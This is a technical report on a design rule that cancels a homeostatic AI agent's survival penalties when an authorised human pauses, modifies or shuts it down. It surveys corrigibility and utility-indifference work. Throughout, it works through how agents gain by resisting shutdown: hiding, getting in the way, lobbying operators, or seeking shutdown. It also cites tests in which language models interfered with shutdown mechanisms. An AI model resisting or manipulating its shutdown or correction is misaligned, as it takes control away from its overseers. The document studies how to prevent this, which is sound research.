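# Exempting human-initiated shutdown from an AI agent's survival penalties

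## Agents with built-in survival drives and the problem of switching them off

A homeostatic agent is an artificial agent, such as a robot or a simulated animal, that receives reward for keeping internal variables like battery charge or temperature near target values. Its designers may also penalize it heavily for ceasing to function. Both incentives (survival penalties, for short) push the agent to look after itself. But an agent that people switch off has also ceased to function, so an agent penalized for this has an incentive to keep away from the switch.

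One way around the difficulty is a rule that cancels the survival penalties whenever an authorised human causes them by pausing, shutting down or modifying the agent. This report calls the rule an exemption and the human's act an intervention. The idea draws on utility indifference, which *Human Control* (2023) describes as a carefully tuned compensatory reward that leaves an agent with no incentive to seek or avoid shutdown. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have combined a homeostatic reward with such an exemption. Assessments of the design therefore have to rely on calculations, which this report illustrates with an imaginary robot, and on indirect evidence from experiments on other kinds of agent.

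### Reward, value and drive

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, which are positive or negative numbers it receives after each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a situation is the total future reward the agent expects if it follows its policy from there. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead adds 8.1 to the current value.

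Usually a programmer simply decides what earns reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived it from the needs of a body instead. They were modelling animals, and they took from the psychologist Clark Hull the notion that food is rewarding because it relieves hunger. In their model the internal state at time $t$ is a list of $N$ variables, $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$, each with a target value, or set-point, $h_i^*$. The drive is a single number that measures how far the whole list lies from its set-points:

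$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}$$

Setting $m = n = 2$ gives ordinary straight-line distance, as Keramati and Gutkin note in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*. For animals, they favour an $n$ larger than $m$, with both above 1. Each further unit of deviation then adds more to the drive than the last, so a food pellet is more rewarding to a hungry rat than to a sated one. For a robot with one variable and equal exponents, the drive is simply the distance from the set-point. If the set-point is 80 per cent charge and the battery is at 50, the drive is 30.

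Designers commonly turn the drive into a reward in one of two ways. The reduction form, which is Keramati and Gutkin's own, pays the agent for the fall in drive from one step to the next:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Charging the battery from 50 to 60 per cent earns 10. Going past the set-point loses reward, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an animal that eats when it is already full. The level form charges the agent for whatever drive it has at each step:

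$$r_t = -D(H_t)$$

Under the level form, a robot whose battery stays at 50 per cent loses 30 on every step until it recharges. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) makes the level form part of a larger reward, which is the task reward minus a cost weighted by λ. The cost grows as internal variables leave their preferred ranges. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared definitions of homeostatic reward in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, and the reduction form performed best.

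Keramati and Gutkin proved that the two forms favour the same behaviour, under two conditions: the agent discounts future reward, and its path ends at the set-point. Write $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_w$ for the drive along a path of $w$ steps, with $D_w = 0$. The discounted sum of reduction-form rewards is

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \dots + \gamma^{w-1}(D_{w-1} - D_w)$$

and collecting terms turns it into

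$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{w-2} D_{w-1}).$$

The agent cannot change its initial drive, $D_0$. The bracketed term is the discounted total of drive along the path, which is what a level-form agent minimises. So the path with the most reward is also the path with the least deprivation. If γ = 1, the bracketed term drops out and the total reward depends only on where the path begins and ends. An undiscounted agent could therefore let its battery run almost flat partway through without reducing its total reward.

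Shutdown interferes with the second condition because a human may stop the agent when it is far from its set-point. Suppose a robot has a drive of 4 and could bring it down to 2 on the next step and to 0 on the step after, with γ = 0.9. If it carries on, its total reward is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 under the reduction form and −2 under the level form, counting from the next step. If someone switches it off at once and no further reward arrives, the total is 0 under both forms. The reduction-form robot therefore gets more reward by running, while the level-form robot gets more by being switched off, even though they have the same body and needs. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) similarly finds that whether idealised general-purpose agents seek or avoid death depends on whether their rewards are positive or negative.

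This is one reason to add a separate penalty for ceasing to function. Simulations of homeostatic agents often have an explicit point of death anyway. In Yoshida's (2025) simulation, energy had a set-point of 0, and the agent "died" and started afresh if the level moved a full unit away in either direction. A designer using the level form has good reason to attach a large negative reward to that point, since otherwise the agent can lose less reward by dying early than by enduring a long deprivation.

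### Self-preservation as a means and as part of the reward

Most of the AI safety literature on shutdown concerns agents with no survival drive. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, trace the problem to the pursuit of objectives in general. A rational agent cannot achieve its objective once it is switched off, so it has an incentive to stay on even without a survival instinct. Having an incentive to do something means only that doing it raises the total reward or utility the agent expects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that an agent that would score higher by continuing may still not resist shutdown, because resistance also requires a policy that aims at the interruption and actions that can affect it. Some language models have met these conditions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026)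 cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which models with access to tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

An agent can also be rewarded for self-preservation for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this might happen by accident. Suppose the human's goal is for the agent to shut down, and the agent's learned reward wrongly includes credit for steps towards that goal. The agent can then gain by staying on and collecting the credit indefinitely. The designer of a homeostatic agent, by contrast, writes survival into the reward on purpose.

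A machine can have both kinds of self-preservation. A robot with a survival penalty and a floor to clean has two reasons to stay on, and exempting human-initiated shutdown from the penalty removes only the first. The robot still values finishing the floor, which it can't do if it is switched off.

### Why researchers want survival drives

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious case for installing survival drives, in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They have in mind robots for eldercare, disaster response and space missions, which have to keep working in conditions that nobody foresaw. They propose giving agents bodies that can degrade and reach states they can't recover from, along with a drive to stay out of those states.

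On this argument, an agent that has to remain viable for a long time benefits from keeping many options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues formalise this as empowerment, roughly how much an agent's actions influence future states. To keep its options open, the agent needs a causal model of itself and its surroundings, which carries over to new situations better than task-specific habits do. Other agents in a shared environment can widen or narrow those options, so helping them becomes useful, and with time the agent may come to treat their condition as part of its own.

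That last step is the doubtful one. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested something close to it in a small simulation. Two agents each had an energy level that was either high or low. Only one of them could reach food, and at each step it could eat or pass food to its partner. An episode failed if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps. When the reward for the agent with the food depended only on its own energy, it rarely passed any. Letting it observe its partner's energy made no real difference. It learned to share once the experimenters added half of the partner's drive to its own, and then both agents lasted through long episodes. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this line of work as support. It does show that homeostatic agents can learn to help, but the helping came from the extra term in the drive, not from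 vulnerability alone.

Candia-Rivera makes a plainer engineering case, with the testable prediction that an agent that tracks its own condition should take fewer unsafe or costly actions and recover faster from disturbances such as a sudden load on its motors. Candia-Rivera also suggests that subtracting a homeostatic cost from the task reward may keep task success from making up for serious internal instability. Subtraction alone can't guarantee this, because a large enough task reward outweighs any finite cost.

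Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a motive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They reply first that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world, with no stake of its own in it, may be more dangerous still. This could be true, but it does not make the homeostatic agent easier to stop. They also reply that vulnerable agents may be more amenable to correction because they share priorities with the people correcting them. This is a conjecture, and Yoshida and Man's result gives some reason to doubt it. If concern for a hungry partner had to be put into the reward explicitly, acceptance of being switched off probably has to be as well.

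A more optimistic view is that homeostatic agents are easy to interrupt by nature. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that simple maximisers often resist shutdown because it threatens their single goal, whereas a homeostatic system assumes that its set-points may change and, once at equilibrium, has no strong incentive to prevent new goals or tasks. A bounded drive does give an agent less to gain from extreme measures than an open-ended goal does. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, points out that under the reduction form an agent can never collect more relief than the drive it started with. But the argument is strongest for an agent already at equilibrium. It offers little support for the same conclusion about an agent with a flat battery, and a separate penalty for ceasing to function applies however full the battery is.

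### A robot with a survival penalty

A robot might, for example, expect to earn a task reward of 10 over the rest of its working life. It would also expect drive penalties totaling 4 if its battery is charged now, or 15 if the battery is depleted. If it ceases to function, it incurs a penalty of 100. All figures are discounted totals, and for simplicity the robot never breaks down if nobody stops it.

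The running value is the total future reward the robot expects if it continues, and the stopped value is the total it expects if someone stops it.

| Battery | Running value | Stopped value, no exemption | Loss from being stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | 10 − 4 = 6 | −100 | 106 |
| Depleted | 10 − 15 = −5 | −100 | 95 |

Losses of this size can distort behaviour long before anyone tries to switch the robot off. Suppose the charged robot puts the chance of a shutdown today at one in ten. If it works, its expected reward is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6. If it hides in a cupboard where nobody can find it, it earns no task reward and still incurs its drive penalties, for a total of −4. Hiding scores higher, so the robot would abandon its work to avoid a ten per cent chance of shutdown.

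Without the penalty of 100, working now gives 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and hiding still gives −4, so the robot works. It still has some reason to avoid the switch, because its expected total would rise from 5.4 to 6 if it could rule out the shutdown without losing anything. That difference of 0.6 is self-preservation as a means, since it comes from the tasks the robot would complete if it were not shut down.

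Calculations like these show which behaviour the reward favours, but a trained agent may behave differently, as it did in Metoyer's recent experiments. The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a homeostatic reward for relieving three artificial needs along the way. Metoyer then gave them an easy action that reset the needs directly. The total reward for relief could never exceed 0.75, and every layout checked had a solution that earned more than that, so the best policy was to use the reset once or twice and then go on to the goal. With a standard learning algorithm, agents that had the reset action learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 for agents without it.

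### The exemption and the five requirements

The exemption takes one extra symbol. Let $p_t$ be the survival penalty at step $t$, meaning the drive penalty plus, if the agent ceases to function at that step, the 100. Then the reward is

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - (1 - x_t)\,p_t$$

where $x_t = 1$ if an authorised human intervention caused the penalty and $x_t = 0$ otherwise. This is essentially Candia-Rivera's reward with a switch on the second term. A robot that falls down the stairs pays in full, and a robot whose operator presses the off button pays nothing. (For a reduction-form agent, $p_t$ would be the rise in drive, plus the same 100.) Most of the difficulty sits inside $x_t$, since someone has to decide who counts as authorised and what counts as a cause.

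*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) advises against repairs such as keeping the survival penalty and adding a second penalty for tampering with the off switch. The agent would still have an incentive to avoid shutdown, so it would have reason to search for ways of doing so that the new penalty's definition doesn't cover. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Exempting human-initiated shutdown from the survival penalty reduces the original incentive instead.

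The same paper supplies the usual yardstick for a stoppable agent. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they study the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. Its utility function should meet at least five requirements:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
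3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successor agents only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, the agent pursues its normal goal.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for altering an agent's goal that satisfies all but the fourth, and an extension to address that one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) changes the requirements themselves, replacing the button with shutdown requests of any kind and limiting the demands to specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing requests, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

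The exemption helps most with the second requirement, because it removes the penalty of 100 that made hiding worthwhile for the robot. It is also compatible with the fifth, because the robot still avoids stairs and flat batteries. The third requirement becomes harder to meet, though. Before the exemption, no robot in the table could gain from being stopped. If the penalty is cancelled and not replaced, being stopped is worth 0, so a depleted robot that expects −5 from carrying on does better if it can get someone to press the button.

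## Deciding which events and which penalties the exemption covers

A program has to compute $x_t$, the switch that cancels the robot's survival penalties, so the designer needs to define the event and its effects precisely.

The exemption should be defined narrowly, or the robot would have no reason to keep off the stairs. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI wired to explosives that someone would set off at the slightest hint of defection. He proposed making the AI indifferent to one specified event that would trigger the explosives, such as the result of a quantum measurement. The rest of its utility function would stay the same, so it would keep its usual reasons to avoid every other kind of destruction. A quantum measurement has a clear outcome, but it is often unclear whether an authorised human stopped the robot.

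### Which interventions produce which penalties

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that people turn agents off for routine maintenance, for upgrades and because of imminent danger. Permanent shutdown is the simplest case, because the robot incurs the penalty of 100 once and has no later steps on which to incur a drive penalty. A pause still affects the robot after it ends, because the battery keeps draining while the robot can't recharge. A pause may also trigger the penalty of 100 if the program that watches for breakdowns treats a few minutes without a signal as the end of the robot.

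Changing a set-point can create a penalty even when the robot's body hasn't changed. A robot at 80 per cent charge with a set-point of 80 has no drive, but if the operator raises the set-point to 95, the drive becomes 15. The exemption should cover that increase for as long as the robot needs to charge the extra 15 points.

Lowering the set-point raises a different problem. Suppose the operator plans to lower it to 60 to spare the battery. After the change, a robot at 60 per cent would incur no penalty. But a robot that plans with its present set-point counts every future hour at 60 as a drive of 20, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Cancelling penalties can't remove this reason, because there would be no penalty to cancel. The designer would have to adjust the value the robot expects from being modified.

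Retraining is similar to shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* treats shutdown as a kind of goal change, and a goal change as shutting down one agent and replacing it with another. If retraining takes the robot offline for a day, the exemption can cover that day like any other pause. But it can't remove the robot's reason to protect its present goals, because an agent with no survival penalties would also have that reason.

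### Evidence of who caused the stop

In the model Soares and colleagues use, certain observations by the agent count as a button press, whether the operator, a burglar or a short circuit produces them. A working robot needs better evidence of what caused the signal.

The best evidence that a human initiated a shutdown is a signed command sent through a channel that the designer has reserved for authorised humans. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, mentions signed messages and remote-control signals as ways to interrupt an agent, and stresses that the aim is to allow interruption in the ways the designers specify, not by anyone at any time. A signature shows which key authorised the command, but not who was holding the key. The command should also include the time it was sent, so that nobody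 can reuse an old one.

Without such a check, an agent may obey the wrong person. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people operate through chat apps, may take instructions from anyone in a shared channel. In a case described in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a stranger only had to copy the owner's display name to get an agent to erase its files, hand over administrative access and switch itself off.

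A physical switch works when the network is down and needs no key, but it shows only that someone pressed it. Other cases leave no direct record, so the system has to infer the cause from what it observed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, allow for this by representing an event as the probability that it happened, given everything the agent did and observed. If, given the logs, there is a 70 per cent chance that a person pulled out the battery, $x_t$ is 0.7 and the robot's penalty is 30 instead of 100. Inference is a poor substitute for a command or a switch because the robot can influence the evidence, for instance by making a failure look like an intervention.

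### A two-hour pause

Suppose the operator pauses the robot for two hours when its battery is at the set-point of 80 per cent. The electronics use 10 points of charge an hour, so the robot restarts at 60. After that, an hour on the charger adds 10 points and an hour of work uses 10. The robot has a level-form reward, which penalizes it for its drive at the end of each hour.

The table gives the total undiscounted drive penalty over the four hours from the start of the pause. In one column the robot recharges as soon as it restarts, and in the other it goes back to work.

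| Exemption from drive penalties | Recharges | Works | Saved by recharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Ends at restart | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Ends six hours after restart | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinking allowance | 0 | 60 | 60 |

An exemption that ends at restart cancels the penalty of 30 that builds up during the pause, but the robot still incurs another 10 while it recharges. This gives it a reason to avoid pauses, in addition to the work it would miss.

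A homeostatic agent could act on that reason in advance. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which a cue preceded daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to counteract the drop. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents with a homeostatic reward learned the same response. A robot that had learned to associate its operator's footsteps with a pause that drains its battery might charge beforehand, which is harmless, or it might move out of the operator's reach.

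Extending the exemption to six hours after restart removes the leftover 10, but it also removes the immediate reason to recharge. A robot that kept working would have a flat battery at the end of the sixth hour. A far-sighted robot would still recharge in time to avoid the later penalties, but each pause would give it six hours without penalties for a low battery, so it might seek pauses.

A better rule exempts only the deviation that the pause caused, and only for as long as a robot charging normally would need to correct it. Let $a_t$ be an allowance that starts at 20 on restart and falls by 10 an hour. The robot then pays

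$$\max(0,\; D(H_t) - a_t).$$

If the robot recharges at once, its drive never exceeds the allowance and it receives no penalty. If it works instead, its drive is 30 and then 40 while the allowance is 10 and then 0, so its penalty is 60. The pause no longer adds to its drive penalties, and recharging still reduces them by exactly as much as it would with no exemption. A robot that was already at 50 per cent when the operator paused it should still be penalised for the 30 points it was missing, so the allowance should stay at 20 until a robot charging normally would have made up those 30 points.

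The reduction form needs different treatment because it rewards the robot for falls in drive. With γ = 0.9 per hour and no exemption, the robot loses 10 and 9 as the battery drains, then gains 8.1 and 7.29 as it recharges, so the pause produces a net loss of only 3.61. If the designer cancels the two losses but still rewards recovery, the pause produces a gain of 15.39, which gives the robot a reason to seek it. Withholding the rewards for recovery would leave the robot no reason to recharge. It is better to leave the drive rewards unchanged, cancel only the penalty for ceasing to function, and add a fixed reward worth 3.61 at the start of the pause.

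### Borderline cases

Suppose someone unplugs the charger to use the socket for a kettle and gives the robot no command. If the exemption applied, the robot would have no reason to find another socket or sound an alarm, and could sit on the unpowered dock until its battery ran flat. If the exemption doesn't apply and the person meant to disable the robot, it has an incentive to plug itself back in or guard the socket. Penalising is the safer default because the robot is still running and can act to recharge, and anyone who wants to stop it can use the switch. Setting $x_t$ to 0.5 would halve the incentive to find another socket without eliminating the incentive to guard this one.

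A human sets up an automatic timeout but does not act when it triggers. Orseau and Armstrong count automatic stops as interruptions, for example when a system recognises that the robot is at the edge of a cliff. For the exemption, it matters more whether the robot's own neglect can trigger the stop. A shutdown at ten every night is safe to exempt, and penalising it would give the robot a reason to tamper with the clock. But exempting a cut-out that stops the robot at 5 per cent charge would let the robot neglect its battery without ever incurring the penalty of 100. Penalising that cut-out gives the robot little reason to disable it, since a flat battery would soon stop the robot anyway.

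When a faulty update crashes the robot, an authorised human caused the crash. If one update in fifty crashes the robot and each crash carries a penalty of 100, every update has an expected penalty of 2, which gives the robot a reason to avoid updates. But an exemption for all crashes that follow an update would never end, since everything the robot does afterwards depends on the new software. The robot would then have no reason to avoid falls. One compromise is to keep the robot on its dock for a test period after each update, when it has few opportunities to neglect itself, and to exempt crashes only during that period.

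The hardest case is a stop by an unauthorised person. Exempting it leaves the robot with no survival reason to avoid thieves, but penalising it can bring back the behaviour the exemption was meant to prevent. The charged robot that hides in a cupboard to avoid a ten per cent chance of shutdown would still hide if only passers-by were likely to stop it, and its operator couldn't find it either.

*Corrigibility Transformation* takes the stricter view. Its gridworld experiment had two tiles that could send shutdown signals, each with a button to disable it, but only one tile was designated. Agents were meant to disable the undesignated tile and accept signals from the other. Agents trained with the paper's method did this at a high rate, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. These agents had no survival drive, and the two tiles were easy to tell apart.

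The case for exempting any press of the physical switch is strong for a robot that works among people. Perez recounts the death of a man whose shirt caught in a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. Open access carries a risk, since a needless stop can injure riders, but people would be even less likely to stop a robot in an emergency if it avoided bystanders. Locks and access logs can deter thieves without giving the robot a reason to avoid people. The stricter rule should apply to network commands, because strangers can send them from anywhere.

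### Keeping the stop mechanism outside the agent

Cancelling a penalty doesn't stop a robot, so operators also need to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, through mechanisms it can't tamper with. These mechanisms should be outside the agent's reasoning, because the agent can weigh an instruction against other considerations. Perez cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which most language models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message. IMDA advises placing kill switches in a separate control layer that the agent cannot access or modify. In the robot, this could be a small controller that cuts power to the motors and takes no input from the learning system.

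Cutting power at once isn't always safe. A robot halfway down the stairs, for example, should reach a landing first. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that safe shutdown behaviour is hard to define. Penalties for avoidable damage should continue while the robot is still moving. They should also continue under milder measures such as a speed limit, which leave the robot able to protect itself.

An external controller works only once someone uses it, so it can't prevent the robot from hiding beforehand, staying out of radio range or concealing a fault that would lead the operator to stop it. The exemption reduces the incentive to do these things. The controller can also make the exemption more reliable by recording the time and source of each stop and setting $x_t$ from that record. If the robot can't alter the record, the exemption no longer depends on the robot's judgement of who caused the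 stop.

For the imaginary household robot, with a level-form reward, these choices give the following specification.

| Event | Evidence required | Penalties cancelled | End of exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Signed command or switch | Ceasing to function; drive during the pause; drive within the allowance | When the allowance reaches zero |
| Permanent shutdown | Signed command or switch | Ceasing to function | None |
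| Change of set-point | Signed command | Drive created by the change | After a normal recharge to the new level |
| Retraining or update | Signed command | As for a pause, plus crashes on the dock | End of the test period, or of the allowance if later |
| Scheduled timeout | Controller's clock | As for a pause | As for a pause |
| Low-battery cut-out | Not applicable | None | Not applicable |
| Charger unplugged, no command | Not applicable | None | Not applicable |
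| Network command with no valid signature | Not applicable | None | Not applicable |

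## Setting the value of being stopped

Cancelling the penalty of 100 gives permanent shutdown by an authorised human a value of 0 for the robot. The robot would be indifferent to shutdown only if the expected value of carrying on were also 0, but it is 6 for the charged robot and −5 for the depleted one.

Write $V_{\text{run}}$ for the running value, $V_{\text{stop}}$ for the stopped value and $p$ for the chance of shutdown. The robot's expected total is

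$$(1-p)\,V_{\text{run}} + p\,V_{\text{stop}} = V_{\text{run}} - p\,(V_{\text{run}} - V_{\text{stop}}).$$

An action that changes $p$ by 0.3 therefore changes the total by 0.3 times the gap between the two values. The robot would give up at most that much reward to take the action, if it loses that reward whether or not it is shut down.

| Battery | Stopped value | Gap | Most the robot would give up |
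|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | −100 (no exemption) | 106 | 31.8 to avoid shutdown |
| Charged | 0 | 6 | 1.8 to avoid shutdown |
| Depleted | −100 (no exemption) | 95 | 28.5 to avoid shutdown |
| Depleted | 0 | −5 | 1.5 to bring shutdown about |

The exemption removes most of the charged robot's incentive to avoid being stopped, but it gives the depleted robot an incentive to be stopped. Setting the value of being stopped to 0 would be right only for a robot whose future drive penalties equaled its future task reward.

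A small difference between the value an agent places on running and on being shut down matters most when the agent can influence its shutdown with little effort. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence their own shutdown and judge their actions only by the prospects that result. Such an agent reliably prevents a shutdown if it prefers the prospect of running, and reliably causes one if it prefers the prospect of being shut down. Designers can avoid this result either by building an agent that doesn't judge its actions only by those prospects, for instance one that is averse to tampering with the shutdown button as such, or by removing the difference in value.

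### The sign of the rewards

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied what happens when nobody sets a value for being stopped. In their model, the probabilities an agent assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that it dies and observes nothing more. They proved that an agent maximising its expected reward behaves as though death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If they are all negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

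These theorems concern idealised agents that know exactly how their environment works, and nobody could build the most general of them. But the same arithmetic applies to any robot that receives nothing after shutdown. Suppose a designer adds 1 to the reward at every step, perhaps to make the training logs easier to read. With γ = 0.9, this adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the value of every way of running indefinitely, so the robot still ranks them in the same order. But the depleted robot's value for running rises from −5 to 5, while its value for being stopped stays at 0. It would now give up 1.5 to avoid shutdown, the same amount it would previously have given up to bring shutdown about.

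### What zero means under each form of reward

A stopped value of 0 means different things under the two forms of homeostatic reward. Under the level form, the robot receives 0 at a step only if its drive is 0, so a stopped value of 0 scores it as if all its needs were met forever, even if its battery was flat when someone switched it off. Under the reduction form, the reward is 0 whenever the drive stays the same, so a stopped value of 0 scores the robot as if its drive stayed forever at the level it had when it was stopped.

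To compare them, let $d$ be the drive at the moment of shutdown, and let $L = D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots$ be the discounted total of drive the robot would go through if it carried on. Leaving task rewards aside, the running value is $-L$ under the level form. Under the reduction form it is

$$d - (1-\gamma)L,$$

by the same rearrangement as in Keramati and Gutkin's proof. (The path no longer has to end at the set-point, because discounting shrinks the leftover term to nothing as long as the drive is bounded.) The quantity $(1-\gamma)L$ is a weighted average of future drive, with the near future counting most.

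So a level-form robot always does at least as well by being stopped, and it gains more the more deprivation it expects. A reduction-form robot prefers to run if its current drive is higher than the average it expects, and to be stopped if it is lower. The robot whose drive would fall from 4 to 2 and then to 0 has $L = 2$, which gives the values of −2 and 3.8 calculated earlier. A robot that is at its set-point but about to start a long job, which will raise its drive to 10 and keep it there, has $L = 100$. Its running value is −100 under the level form and −10 under the reduction form, so it would rather be switched off under either form.

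With a stopped value of 0, an operator should expect a reduction-form robot to have the strongest incentive to avoid the switch just before it recharges and the strongest incentive to seek it just afterwards. A level-form robot never has a survival-related incentive to avoid the switch, though it may still avoid being stopped so that it can finish its work.

### Fixed values that are too low or too high

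A designer could choose some other fixed utility for the agent to receive when it shuts down after someone presses its button. Soares and colleagues prove that if this utility is too low, the agent will prefer an action that makes a press less likely to its default action, even if that action lowers its utility when it keeps running (Theorem 1). The threshold depends on the action. They also prove that if the fixed utility is high enough, the agent will give up some utility to make a press more likely (Theorem 2).

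Suppose the charged robot has a 0.6 chance of staying on if it simply gets on with its work. By parking somewhere awkward it can raise that chance to 0.9, at a cost of 1 if it keeps running. By getting in its operator's way it can lower the chance to 0.3, at the same cost. In general, with a cost $c$, a default chance $q$ of staying on and a change of $\delta$ in that chance, the two thresholds are

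$$V_{\text{run}} - c - \frac{qc}{\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{run}} - c + \frac{qc}{\delta}.$$

For this robot the limits are 3 and 7. Parking awkwardly is worthwhile if the stopped value is below 3, and getting in the way is worthwhile if it is above 7. Between those limits, neither is worthwhile. If the manoeuvres lose the robot only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 5.7 and 6.1. Soares and colleagues make the same point: a rough match may do when manipulation loses the agent a lot of utility, but the match has to become more exact as that loss shrinks. In their simplest model, they set the shutdown utility equal to the most the agent could achieve if nobody pressed the button.

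Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this balance over a longer period. The agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, after which it loses 2 for each one. It can also build electric cars, or divert a tenth of its production into lobbying for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press. When that reward was 1.5 or less, the agent lobbied for a later press. When it was 2.5 or more, the agent lobbied for an earlier one, and at exactly 2 it did not lobby. The simulated agent planned perfectly and did not learn.

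Holtman also points out that designers have to build the exact balance into the reward before the agent starts. If people set the value of being stopped when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby them about it.

### Matching the stopped value to the running value

Armstrong's 2010 construction avoids choosing a number by defining the adjustment in terms of the agent's own utility function. Take a random event with two outcomes, and suppose that one of them triggers the shutdown. Group together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to the event, and call the group $E$. Within it, $E_1$ contains the worlds where the shutdown happens and $E_0$ those where it doesn't. Let $u$ be the agent's original utility function and $U$ its average over a set of worlds, weighted by probability. The new utility function $v$ is the same as $u$ everywhere except in $E_1$, where

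$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

The average of $v$ is then $U(E_0)$ over both $E_0$ and $E_1$. Armstrong proved that, before the event, such an agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of shutdown.

The adjustment shifts every shutdown world in a group by the same amount, so the agent still prefers some ways of stopping to others. Suppose carrying on has an average utility of 6 for a charged robot. If the robot is stopped, it is equally likely to stop clear of a doorway, with a utility of 0, or in the doorway, with a utility of −4. Stopping has an average utility of −2, so the adjustment adds 8 to both outcomes. Stopping clear of the doorway is now worth 8 and stopping in it is worth 4, and the average is 6, the same as for carrying on.

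The direction of the adjustment also matters. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that if designers adjust the value of shutdown worlds to match that of running worlds, the agent will act as if shutdown never happened. The reverse adjustment would make it act as if shutdown always happened, and a robot that plans on being switched off has little reason to charge its battery or start cleaning.

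Armstrong wanted a truly random event, such as a quantum measurement, partly because an agent can't change its probability. The 2015 version puts the random event on the wire that carries the shutdown signal. The event lets the signal through almost every time, so the shutdown works in practice, and the rare worlds where it blocks the signal are used for $E_0$. If the agent became certain that the signal would always get through, the formula would divide zero by zero.

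The 2010 paper also suggests a test for reviewers who have a cruder version of the agent's utility function that they can understand. They can pick any set of histories leading up to the event and check that the average adjusted utility is the same whether or not the event happens. For the robot, this could mean comparing simulated shutdowns with simulated near-misses, first with a full battery and then with a flat one.

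Soares and colleagues adapted the construction to a shutdown button. Their agent takes an action $a_1$, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. It has a normal utility function $U_N$ and a shutdown utility function $U_S$, which rewards stopping safely. The combined utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does,} \end{cases}$$

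where the compensation term is

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

Adding the first expectation compensates the agent for what it loses from a press, and subtracting the second removes what it would gain from one. $f$ doesn't depend on the second action, so after a press it is a constant and the agent picks the action that $U_S$ rates highest. This keeps the definition from being circular, even though both expectations depend on the agent's later actions, which depend on $U$. For example, a robot that receives a stop command halfway down the stairs still has good reason to reach the landing before it stops.

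By Theorem 4, such an agent will not give up any utility, however little, to change the probability of a press. If nobody presses the button, the agent's expected utility is $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$ by definition. If somebody presses it, the two expectations of $U_S$ cancel and leave the same quantity. The probability of a press therefore does not affect the agent's expected utility, and the agent chooses the first action that is best assuming no press. Parking awkwardly would lower the charged robot's utility by 0.1, giving it 5.9 whether or not anyone stopped it, while carrying on with its work gives it 6.

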